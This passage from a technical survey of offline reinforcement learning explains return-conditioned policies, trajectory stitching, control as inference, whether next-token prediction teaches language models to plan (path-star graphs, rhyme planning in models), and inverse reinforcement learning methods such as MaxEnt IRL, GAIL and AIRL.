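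Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to actions. A return of 1 in the gambling game does not meet this condition, because it implies that the gamble will win. In a deterministic environment, the outcome gives no such information, and repeating a sequence of actions that worked once will work again.

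Their own method, ESPER, replaces the return with an average that luck does not affect:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Training penalises it if knowing an episode's group helps another network to predict the environment's next state, and rewards it if the group helps to predict the player's actions.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains as before, but with this average as the outcome in its input.

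In the gambling game, a group might contain all the episodes with the same action. The risky gamble is then labeled −2.5 even when it won, and only the safe action is labeled 1. The Decision Transformer's best average return in this game was −0.02, while ESPER scored 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where random tiles appear, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns deliberately low estimates of action values from a log, won 70%. Using all 5 million steps of the log instead of 5% did not improve return conditioning. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with training settings and with how the episodes are grouped.

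### Joining parts of different trajectories

Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, a conditioned policy can fail because no single recorded episode shows the whole solution. Suppose one van has often driven from the depot over a bridge to the station, and another has driven from the hospital over the same bridge to the airport. No van has gone from the depot to the airport, but a person with both logs could easily plan that route.

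A value-based method can also find the route from the depot to the airport. It learns that the bridge has a high value when the airport is the goal, and the Bellman recursion passes this value back to the road from the depot to the bridge. Researchers call this stitching. The training data for a policy conditioned on the destination includes "depot" and "airport" as inputs, but never together, so training does not determine which way the policy should turn. Recording more of the same two trips would not change this.

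*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty as a form of distribution shift, because pairs of start and goal that never occur in one episode lie outside the training distribution. Ghugare and colleagues built maze datasets in which every test required such a pair. Both the Decision Transformer and the simpler RvS method performed poorly. Ten times as much data improved the Decision Transformer's results very little, and adding layers had no effect.

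They also found that most of the start and goal pairs in the mazes of D4RL, a standard collection of tests, appeared together in the training data, so a good score on those mazes didn't show that a method could stitch. Their remedy is to add artificial examples. When two episodes pass through the same place, the algorithm replaces the first episode's goal with a later state from the second. In the van example, it would label the turn from the depot to the bridge as a turn towards the airport. The added examples improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. Creating them requires a measure of how close states are to each other, which is hard to find for complex inputs such as images.

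A policy that sees the whole episode so far has an extra disadvantage. Every recorded trip that started at the depot continued from the bridge to the station, so a policy that knows the trip began at the depot is more likely to take the wrong road. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated object that had to move around a wall. Some recorded paths led from the start to the middle of the route, and others led from there to the goal. RvS, which used only the current state, did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added paths that led from the start in a different direction, RvS failed as well. In the first test, it had followed the most common behaviour to a place from which recorded paths led to the goal, rather than stitching paths together.

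Several later methods reintroduce values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names two variants designed for stitching, the Q-learning Decision Transformer and the Elastic Decision Transformer. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds the probability of reaching the goal to the policy's input and then maximises that probability. The paper says earlier methods of this kind have limited stitching ability.

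Stitching may not always require temporal-difference learning, which trains value estimates on later value estimates. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) trained agents to push two boxes to their targets while a third was already in place, then tested them with all three out of place. Most methods that learned from the outcomes of complete episodes performed nearly as well as in training, perhaps because their networks represented related states in similar ways. But these methods still learned values, so the result does not show that a return-conditioned policy would also perform well.

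### When conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the best possible policy under these conditions:

- **The environment is nearly deterministic.** At every step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most ε.
- **The data cover the target.** From every starting state, the recorded players achieve the requested return with probability at least α.
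- **The target is right.** The user asks for the return that the best policy would achieve, and the program lowers it by each reward received.

The expected return is then at most ε(1/α + 3)H² below the best possible, where H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, the shortfall in a 10-step episode is at most 1.3, out of a maximum return of 10. For 100 steps the bound is 130, so it guarantees nothing, because the maximum return is only 100. If ε is zero, the policy is optimal for any α above zero, given unlimited data.

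With limited data, a small α is a serious problem even in a deterministic environment. In another of their examples, the player first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, one action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the recorded players take it with probability 0.1. On the worse branch, one action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and players take it with probability 0.5. A total of 3 requires three of the rare choices, which have a combined probability of 0.001, or six of the common ones, with a probability of about 0.016. A model conditioned on a return of 3 therefore picks the better branch only 6% of the time. It prefers that branch only if the requested return is higher than the worse branch can ever give. With 20-step episodes, fewer than one in ten billion recorded episodes would have such a return. A value-based method only needs enough examples of each action in each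 state to learn the action's reward and the state it leads to.

On early benchmarks, return conditioning did well. Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and with behaviour cloning, which used the same network without the return. On four Atari games, with 0 for random play and 100 for a professional player, the average scores were:

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
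|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, Decision Transformer had an average score of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behavior cloning. But these tasks and the Atari games are deterministic or close to it, so luck has little effect on the outcomes.

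On other data, such as mazes where the recorded behaviour was highly random, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did far better. The Decision Transformer came first on a task with a simulated hand and a pen when there were only 25 human demonstrations, but value-based methods caught up when there were 5,000 expert demonstrations. Conditioning seems most useful when the recorded behaviour is already good and there is too little data to learn reliable values.

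It may not be necessary even then. Chen and colleagues had noticed that cloning only the best episodes often matched their method. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that such filtered cloning did as well or better on tasks with rare rewards. Bayes' rule suggests why. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the policy conditioned on success is the one that a cloner would learn from the successful episodes alone. Failed episodes can help only by teaching the network something general about the task. Filtered cloning also needs no target return, which can take a lot of work to tune when the right value is unknown, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

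Some recent robot systems still use conditioning but change the outcome they condition on. *π∗0.6* (2025) controls a robot with a model that takes camera images and written instructions as input. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, its training method, RECAP, first learns a value function from recorded attempts. RECAP uses this function to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the recorded policy's average in that situation. The robot's policy is then trained by supervised learning, with an extra input that indicates whether the advantage is high. When the robot is in use, the program sets this input to high. The label now describes a single action rather than a whole episode, with its luck and later mistakes, but its accuracy depends on the learned value function, which the Decision Transformer was meant to make unnecessary.

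### Control as inference

Conditioning on success also has a more general form, known as control as inference, which treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable Oₜ to every step of a decision problem. It equals 1 if the step is "optimal", with probability

p(Oₜ = 1|s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

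Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a valid probability, which one can arrange by subtracting the highest reward from all of them. If actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a trajectory τ, given that every step is optimal, is proportional to

p(τ) × exp(total reward of τ)

where p(τ) comes from the transition probabilities. In a deterministic environment, the most probable trajectory is therefore the one with the highest reward, and finding it is the same as planning.

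In a random environment, this calculation is too optimistic about chance. Working backwards from the last step gives a version of the Bellman recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′))

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state. Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth −2, while a gamble leads to a state worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, and neither action has an immediate reward. The gamble is worth −5 on average, but the formula gives it a value of ln(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69. The resulting policy chooses the gamble 79% of the time.

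Conditioning on optimality has changed the probabilities of the environment as well as the actions, just as choosing lucky episodes did in the gambling game. Given that everything turns out well, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.99995, and the calculation uses this probability as if the player could bring it about.

Levine's correction is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The task is then to find the policy whose trajectories are as close as possible to the conditioned distribution, using a standard measure of difference called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is equivalent to maximising

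E[Σ (r(s, a) + entropy of π(·|s))]

Entropy measures how random the policy is, so this approach is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The new recursion uses the ordinary average over next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The gamble is now worth −5, but the policy still takes it about 5% of the time because the objective rewards randomness. The strength of this effect depends on the temperature, a number that divides all rewards. At a temperature of 0.5, the policy gambles 0.25% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary best policy.

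Holding the transition probabilities fixed does not solve the problem in the card game, because the mistake there is about the player's own later choices. Let the reward at the end of the game be the logarithm of the chance of winning. At a temperature of 1, the maximum-entropy policy picks a diamond first with probability 1/3, just like the model trained on random players. The entropy term adds value to picking a heart because a heart leaves four equally good ways to pick the remaining cards. Lowering the temperature to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 makes the odds of a diamond 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1, the same as after one, two and three rounds of retraining.

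## Whether predicting the next step teaches a model to look ahead

Choosing a good first step often requires working out the steps that follow, but a sequence model predicts only one item at a time. Critics of language models have argued that a model trained this way can only improvise, because nothing makes it decide where a text is going before it starts. The usual reply is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt p and a response made of tokens r₁ to rₙ,

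P(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A model that predicts one step at a time can match any distribution over sequences, including the text of people who plan. Suppose a writer decides to call someone an accountant with probability 0.3 or a lawyer with probability 0.7, then picks the article to match. A model can produce the same phrases at the same rates without choosing a profession first, by writing "an" with probability 0.3 and "a" with probability 0.7, then the profession that fits. But 0.3 is the right probability for "an" only because the writer chooses "accountant" 30% of the time, so a model with exact probabilities has to take later words into account.

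Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this argument but point out that it concerns only what a model can represent, and that training may never find the right probabilities. This problem is separate from compounding error, which can affect even a model that predicts each step well.

### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle to show training failing in this way. It uses a path-star graph, which has a central node with several separate arms. Each node has a number as its label. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order, then gives the start, which is always the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

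Suppose the graph has these two arms, and the goal is 50:

- 17 → 4 → 62 → 29 → 50
- 17 → 81 → 33 → 9 → 76

The answer is 17, 4, 62, 29, 50, which is easy to find by working backwards: 50 can be reached only from 29, 29 only from 62, and 62 only from 4. But the model has to write the path forwards, and the centre, 17, connects to both 4 and 81, so the model must trace an arm internally before it can write the first node after 17.

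Training with teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far. When it predicts 62, it already has 17 and 4 as input, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 4. It can predict 29 and 50 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

The shortcut removes most of the loss. A model that guesses at random among 100 labels has a log loss of 4 ln 100, or about 18.4, over the four nodes after the centre. If it copies from the list of connections, it predicts the last three nodes perfectly and has to guess only whether the first is 4 or 81. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and only looking ahead can reduce it further.

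Learning to do so is hard because the model has to combine three lookups, from 50 to 29, from 29 to 62 and from 62 to 4. Ten candidate operations for each lookup would give 1,000 combinations. A combination with one mistake usually leads to an unrelated node, so getting two lookups right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. The model could have learned the intermediate results from predicting nodes 62 and 29, but it already predicts them by copying. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the number of combinations grows exponentially with path length. They acknowledge an exception when all the lookups are the same operation, as they are here. A model biased toward reusing one operation would then have only ten possibilities to try.

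They trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini was a small transformer without earlier training, GPT-2 Large was a language model that had already learned from text, and Mamba was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence by updating a running summary. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the models fitted the training paths perfectly. On new graphs, all three did about as well as choosing an arm at random. GPT-2 Large found the following percentages of correct paths, where the number of nodes in an arm includes the centre:

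| Graph | Random choice of arm | Standard training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0 |

To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the rest of the path was removed from training, so that GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, it still did no better than chance. Predicting the first node is therefore hard even without copying, and copying does harm by keeping the model from learning anything about that node from the later ones.

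Reversing the path means training the model to write 50, 29, 62, 4, 17. Each step then has only one possible continuation, and even the two smaller models solved all but the 20-arm graphs. Teacherless training keeps the usual order but replaces the correct path in the input with meaningless tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the last nodes first and worked back towards the centre. To produce the first node, it must have computed the rest of the path internally. But this training is much harder. GPT-2 Large failed on two of the graph shapes, GPT-Mini learned only the simplest, and Mamba learned none.

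A model can also avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards in written working before it gives its answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no obvious way to supply such working for tasks like writing a novel, where an early betrayal may make sense only because of a secret revealed near the end. They conjecture that a model trained only on novels would learn to explain twists it has already read but not to prepare its own. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text or much larger models.

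### Learning the task with more data

Ordinary transformers can learn the path-star task. Trainin, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, changed two parts of the training. They generated up to 50 million different graphs for each model, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan, and used each graph only once. They also trained the model to predict the description of the graph as well as the path. With both changes, a transformer that predicted one token at a time got more than 95% of paths right for most graph shapes. A transformer trained on the same 50 million graphs, but not to predict the description, failed to learn the task.

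Trainin and colleagues therefore attribute the failure in the earlier experiments to the training signal rather than to the architecture or to writing from left to right. They suggest that predicting the description makes the model learn how the graph is connected, but they leave the exact reason open. Even with the better signal, 50 million examples were not always enough.

They compared these transformers with discrete diffusion models, which start with every node of the path hidden and fill in the nodes in any order. They report that the diffusion models needed exponentially fewer examples. The diffusion models found the goal at the end of the path, then filled in the node before it, then the one before that, so each step required a single lookup. The ordinary transformers learned single lookups at about the same point in training, but then made little progress for a long time before they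 could choose the right arm. Making the transformers larger shortened this delay but didn't remove it.

The diffusion models did better because they avoided long lookahead, not because they were better at it. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, a diffusion model that filled in one node at a time got almost every node right. Its accuracy fell to 76% when it had to fill in four nodes at once, and to 36% with eight. Trainin and colleagues also joined two stars, so that the path branched near both ends, and gave the model the middle node. The model then filled in the path from the middle outwards.

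A model may also fail to find a good order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, but that some training runs stalled. Many real problems also have no easy direction to work in. For example, knowing that a chess game should end in checkmate doesn't determine which position should come before it.

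### Training on more than the next token

Another remedy, multi-token prediction, trains a single network to predict several upcoming tokens at once, with a separate output for each. The model uses the extra outputs only in training and still writes one token at a time. Developers of large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use such methods.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with half a million training graphs, a hundredth of the number that Trainin and colleagues allowed. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% for every amount of data tested.

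They then used binary trees, in which the path branches at every step before the goal. The path so far no longer determines the next node, so a model cannot find it by copying. Next-token prediction improved on these trees as the data or the model grew, perhaps because choices near the goal need only a short lookahead and give the model a place to start learning. Removing the shortcut therefore helps next-token prediction, but multi-token prediction was still better in most tests, so the shortcut doesn't explain its whole advantage.

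Huang and colleagues found a further reason by analysing a simplified transformer with two layers, on graphs with two arms of three nodes. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start, and the model has to predict the node between them. Two operations are enough:

1. The first layer looks one position back from wherever it is. Since the prompt lists each connection as a pair of nodes, looking back from the second node of a pair finds the first.
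2. The second layer finds the goal in the list of connections and retrieves the node that the first layer found there.

The model can represent this solution, but Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training initially pushes the first layer away from it. An untrained second layer averages over all positions, so the first layer learns to attend to positions where the middle node might be. The middle node is never one position back from the end of the prompt, because the goal is there. With multi-token prediction, an extra output must predict the goal directly from the first layer, so that layer learns to attend one position back. The second layer can then learn its part. The proof covers only this small model and one extra token, but they found a similar backward pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer.

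They also trained models on 3-SAT, a puzzle that requires choosing true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token prediction and 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a different target, the model's own next hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes at a given position. A small extra network is trained to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. This network cannot search the prompt, so the current hidden state must already contain any information it needs about the path. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and hidden-state predictions are both exact, the hidden state contains everything in the past that helps to predict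 the future. Next-token prediction alone does not ensure this, because a transformer can look up earlier tokens when it needs them.

Their method solved nearly all path-star graphs of three shapes with only 200,000 training examples, which had been too few for Bachmann and Nagarajan's standard training. None of the other methods they tried, including multi-token prediction, solved all three shapes. For each shape, they trained the model to predict far enough ahead to reach the goal from the centre, which requires knowing how long the path is.

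They also tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained with next-token prediction solved 33.1% of the puzzles. Looking one step further ahead in training raised this to 39.2% with multi-token prediction and 54.8% with hidden-state prediction. Looking eight steps ahead made the two methods almost equal, at 57.3% and 58.7%. Most false equations came at the end of an answer, where a model that had made poor early choices could reach the target only by writing one.

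The benefits were much smaller for ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The average score on standard language tests was 58.8% with next-token prediction and 59.2% with the best version of their method, though that version was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Most of these tests are multiple-choice and may require little lookahead, so they do not show whether the method improves planning in long texts.

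### Plans inside language models

Models trained on ordinary text can learn to look ahead to some extent. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended with "a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features (patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a concept) for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

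That alone does not show that the model was using a plan, so the researchers changed the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In 25 poems, they also planted a different word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the start of the second line. The model ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time, and often changed the earlier words so that the ending made sense. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests how far these findings extend to other models, notes that the change worked only at the line break. An improvising model would have chosen the rhyme only at the end of the line.

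Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two requirements for this kind of planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to read the later word from the model's activity is not enough. For example, a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has no need to plan, even though one could predict many of its future outputs.

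One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. These changes had little effect when the right word was "a", the more common word, which a model can choose by default.

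The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a suitable rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line. Ma and Rui (2026) reached a similar result in *Where's the Plan?* with more than ten models from three families. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break, more easily in larger models, but replacing this activity changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to draw on the word at the end of the first line.

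*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Adding a pattern of activity associated with a rhyme changed both the last word and the words before it. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, despite the apparent disagreement, because a model may be able to follow a plan that researchers insert without forming one by itself. Hanna and Ameisen also found more planning when they inserted words than when they left the models alone.

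It is harder to show that a model has no plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* points out that a search based on features that make the model write a rhyming word can find only plans that involve such features. These experiments also used short texts and models much smaller than the largest ones, so they don't show how far ahead current leading models plan.

### Planning and the choice of goal

Models trained to predict the next token can learn to plan. Trainin and colleagues' transformers learned to trace a whole path before writing its first step, and a language model that writes "an" because "accountant" will come next is looking ahead by one word. But there is good evidence that this kind of training can make planning hard to learn. This happens when most tokens have an easy shortcut and partial progress on the rest brings no reward. Planning is easier to learn when the model predicts more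 about the future, or when it can write the steps in a simpler order.

Learning to plan also doesn't determine what a model plans for. Suppose a tenth of the training examples for the two-armed graph record a path to the end of the wrong arm, and nothing in the prompt identifies them. A model that can trace the arms gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, which reduces its log loss on the first step from about 0.69 to 0.33. Training therefore rewards looking ahead, but the model with the lowest loss still goes to the wrong end a tenth of the time.

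The rhyming experiments similarly separated planning from its goal. When the researchers inserted "green" as the target word, the model often wrote a sensible line leading to it, even though "green" did not rhyme. In the graph example, if 90% of the recorded paths led to the wrong end, the same training would reward a model for finding the goal and then usually avoiding it.

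## Inferring goals from recorded choices

A model that can plan still needs a goal, and a log of choices often doesn't include one. But the choices are evidence of what people wanted, because people with different goals tend to act differently. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this evidence to look for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for a policy that earns it.

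Suppose the delivery driver leaves the depot for town A or town B equally often, and the log doesn't show which. As before, the quicker road (left to A, right to B) takes 10 minutes and the other takes 30. If the driver's choices follow the conditional logit model, with probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1 × minutes), the chance of a left turn is 0.88 on a trip to A and 0.12 on a trip to B. After a left turn, Bayes' rule gives

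P(A|left) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

If only a tenth of trips went to A, the probability that the driver was heading there would be 0.45, and we would need to see later turns to identify the destination. The calculation is valid here because the driver knew the destination when turning. In the box example, a similar calculation led the model to a wrong conclusion because the model had picked its box at random.

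The calculation assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists it as one of three standard assumptions in the field, along with optimal choice and a version of maximum entropy.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

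In the example, we knew how much the driver disliked long trips and inferred the destination. More often, researchers know the destination and want to infer what the driver cares about. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a widely used method for this. They describe each route ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward of a route is θ·f(ζ), where θ holds one weight per feature. The probability of a route is

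P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′))

with the sum over all routes to the same destination. Learning the weights takes four steps:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work out how often the model would use each road with these weights.
3. Compare the model's average features with those of the recorded routes.
4. Raise the weight of any feature the model has too little of, lower the weight of any it has too much of, and return to step 2 until the averages match.

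Suppose that on 100 trips to A, the driver took the left road 88 times and the right road 12 times, for an average of 12.4 minutes. If travel time is the only feature and its weight is 0, the model uses both roads equally and averages 20 minutes. This is longer than the driver's average, so training makes the weight negative. At about −0.1 per minute, the model also averages 12.4 minutes, and learning stops. The procedure minimises log loss on whole routes, so it is still supervised learning, but it can adjust only the reward.

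If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy that matches the driver's average feature values earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can therefore come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward.

However, many different sets of routes can have the same averages. In a second paper on the method, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by predicting routes that avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and go in circles on that one. The formula above avoids such solutions because it gives the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the averages,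 so it favours particular routes no more than the match requires.

Step 2 is a planning problem in itself. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm cannot list them. Instead it works backwards from the destination, where Z is 1, using

Z(s) = Σ exp(reward of road a) × Z(end of road a)

with the sum over the roads that leave s. This resembles the Bellman recursion, with a sum of exponentials in place of the highest value. Each road's share of the sum is the probability of taking it, and a forward pass from the start then shows how often the model uses every road. All of this has to happen again whenever the weights change.

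When actions have random results, the 2008 method uses an approximation that overvalues risky actions. Control as inference had the same problem before Levine's correction. Maximum causal entropy, a later version of the 2008 method, avoids it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

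Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest estimated travel time.

The second paper added traffic reports and the time of day, and compared the reward model with models that counted past turns at each intersection. Given the destination, the reward model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly, versus 86.2% for the best counting model. One counting model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3% as the researchers specified destinations more precisely, because few past trips matched both the intersection and the exact destination. The reward model avoids this problem because every trip helps to estimate the same weights.

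The same quantities can also reveal a destination from part of a route:

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(current position) / Z(start)

Here the algorithm computes Z separately for each possible destination. A detour makes a destination less likely because it leaves the driver with only poor routes there. After a tenth of a trip, the model's predicted destination was on average 6.7 km from the true one, and after nine tenths it was 3.3 km from it. An existing method based on the efficiency of the route so far had errors of 7.7 and 3.7 km.

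### Adversarial imitation

Solving a planning problem after every change of reward is slow in large environments. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) showed that imitation alone does not require inferring a reward. Ho and Ermon proved that unrestricted inverse reinforcement learning, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, produces a policy that visits every combination of state and action as often as the expert does. Their algorithm, GAIL, tries to match these frequencies directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to train the learner to produce states and actions that the classifier labels as the expert's.

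Unlike behaviour cloning, this method penalises a policy for drifting into states the expert rarely visits, so it can correct the errors that accumulate in cloning. The learner has to act in the environment or a simulator during training, but it doesn't need more answers from the expert.

GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that once the imitation is perfect, the classifier gives every state and action a probability of 0.5. It then has no information about which outcomes are better.

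### Using an inferred reward on a changed map

Once the roadworks make the left road to A a 50-minute trip, a planner with the inferred weight of −0.1 per minute scores the left road −5 and the right road −3, so it turns right, while a copied policy still turns left. The weight applies to minutes rather than to a particular road, so it remains valid when the times change. In the taxi model, congestion lowers the reward for one road and makes the alternatives more likely, without relearning anything else. The planner does need the new travel times, and the reward must describe what the driver wanted rather than how the driver used to get it.

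An inferred reward can fail this second requirement even if it explains the old behaviour perfectly. Suppose the left road crosses a bridge, and a learner infers a reward that adds a bonus of 5 for turning left at the depot and a penalty of 5 for leaving the bridge. These cancel out on the old map, so a trip to A is still worth −1 by the left road and −3 by the right. If the roadworks divert the left road away from the bridge, the penalty no longer applies. The 50-minute trip by the left road is then worth −5 + 5 = 0, which is more than −3, so the planner turns left.

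Fu and colleagues explain this with a general result on reward shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change the best policy, whatever function of the state Φ is. (The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and it is 1 in the bridge example.) But if the learned reward ties this added term to an action, the term's value depends on where that action used to lead.

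"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduces AIRL, an algorithm that lets the reward depend only on the current state and uses a second function to account for reward shaping. The paper proves that a reward learned this way gives the right policy under any transition probabilities if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training environment meets a technical condition, and that no other kind of reward can have this guarantee. The restriction excludes goals about actions themselves, such as avoiding sharp turns, unless the state records those actions. In the paper's experiments, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL in the original environment and did far better when the environment changed.

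Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) say in a position paper, *Beyond Mimicry*, that changes of this kind are still a common cause of failure. They propose measuring how far a test situation can differ from the training situations before an imitator's success rate falls below a chosen level.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The bridge example is a case of a problem that Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified when they introduced algorithms for the task. A reward explains an optimal expert if, in every state, the expert's action has a value at least as high as any other:

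Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

Many reward functions can make the same recorded choices optimal. If a driver always takes the left road, the driver may want a short trip or prefer the view. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the expert's policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin, but this is a rule of thumb and may not find the true reward.

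Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, changes no decision in any environment. The remaining ambiguity matters because two rewards can lead to the same choices on the old map and different choices on a new one. Observing the expert in other environments can remove this ambiguity. A driver who wants short trips turns right during the roadworks, while one who likes the view may still turn left. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough if a researcher can choose any transition probabilities. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a version where a person gives a new demonstration whenever surprised by the machine's behaviour in a new task.

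Researchers usually can't change the environments in which experts act. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) therefore asked what can be inferred about a reward from two experts who share it and act in two given environments. They assume that the experts act noisily and that their action probabilities are known exactly. Observing one expert leaves one number per state undetermined, because any set of state values is compatible with the behaviour under some reward. Observing a second expert in a different environment can determine the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when it does. The test uses the transition probabilities of both environments, and small errors in these can make its result misleading.

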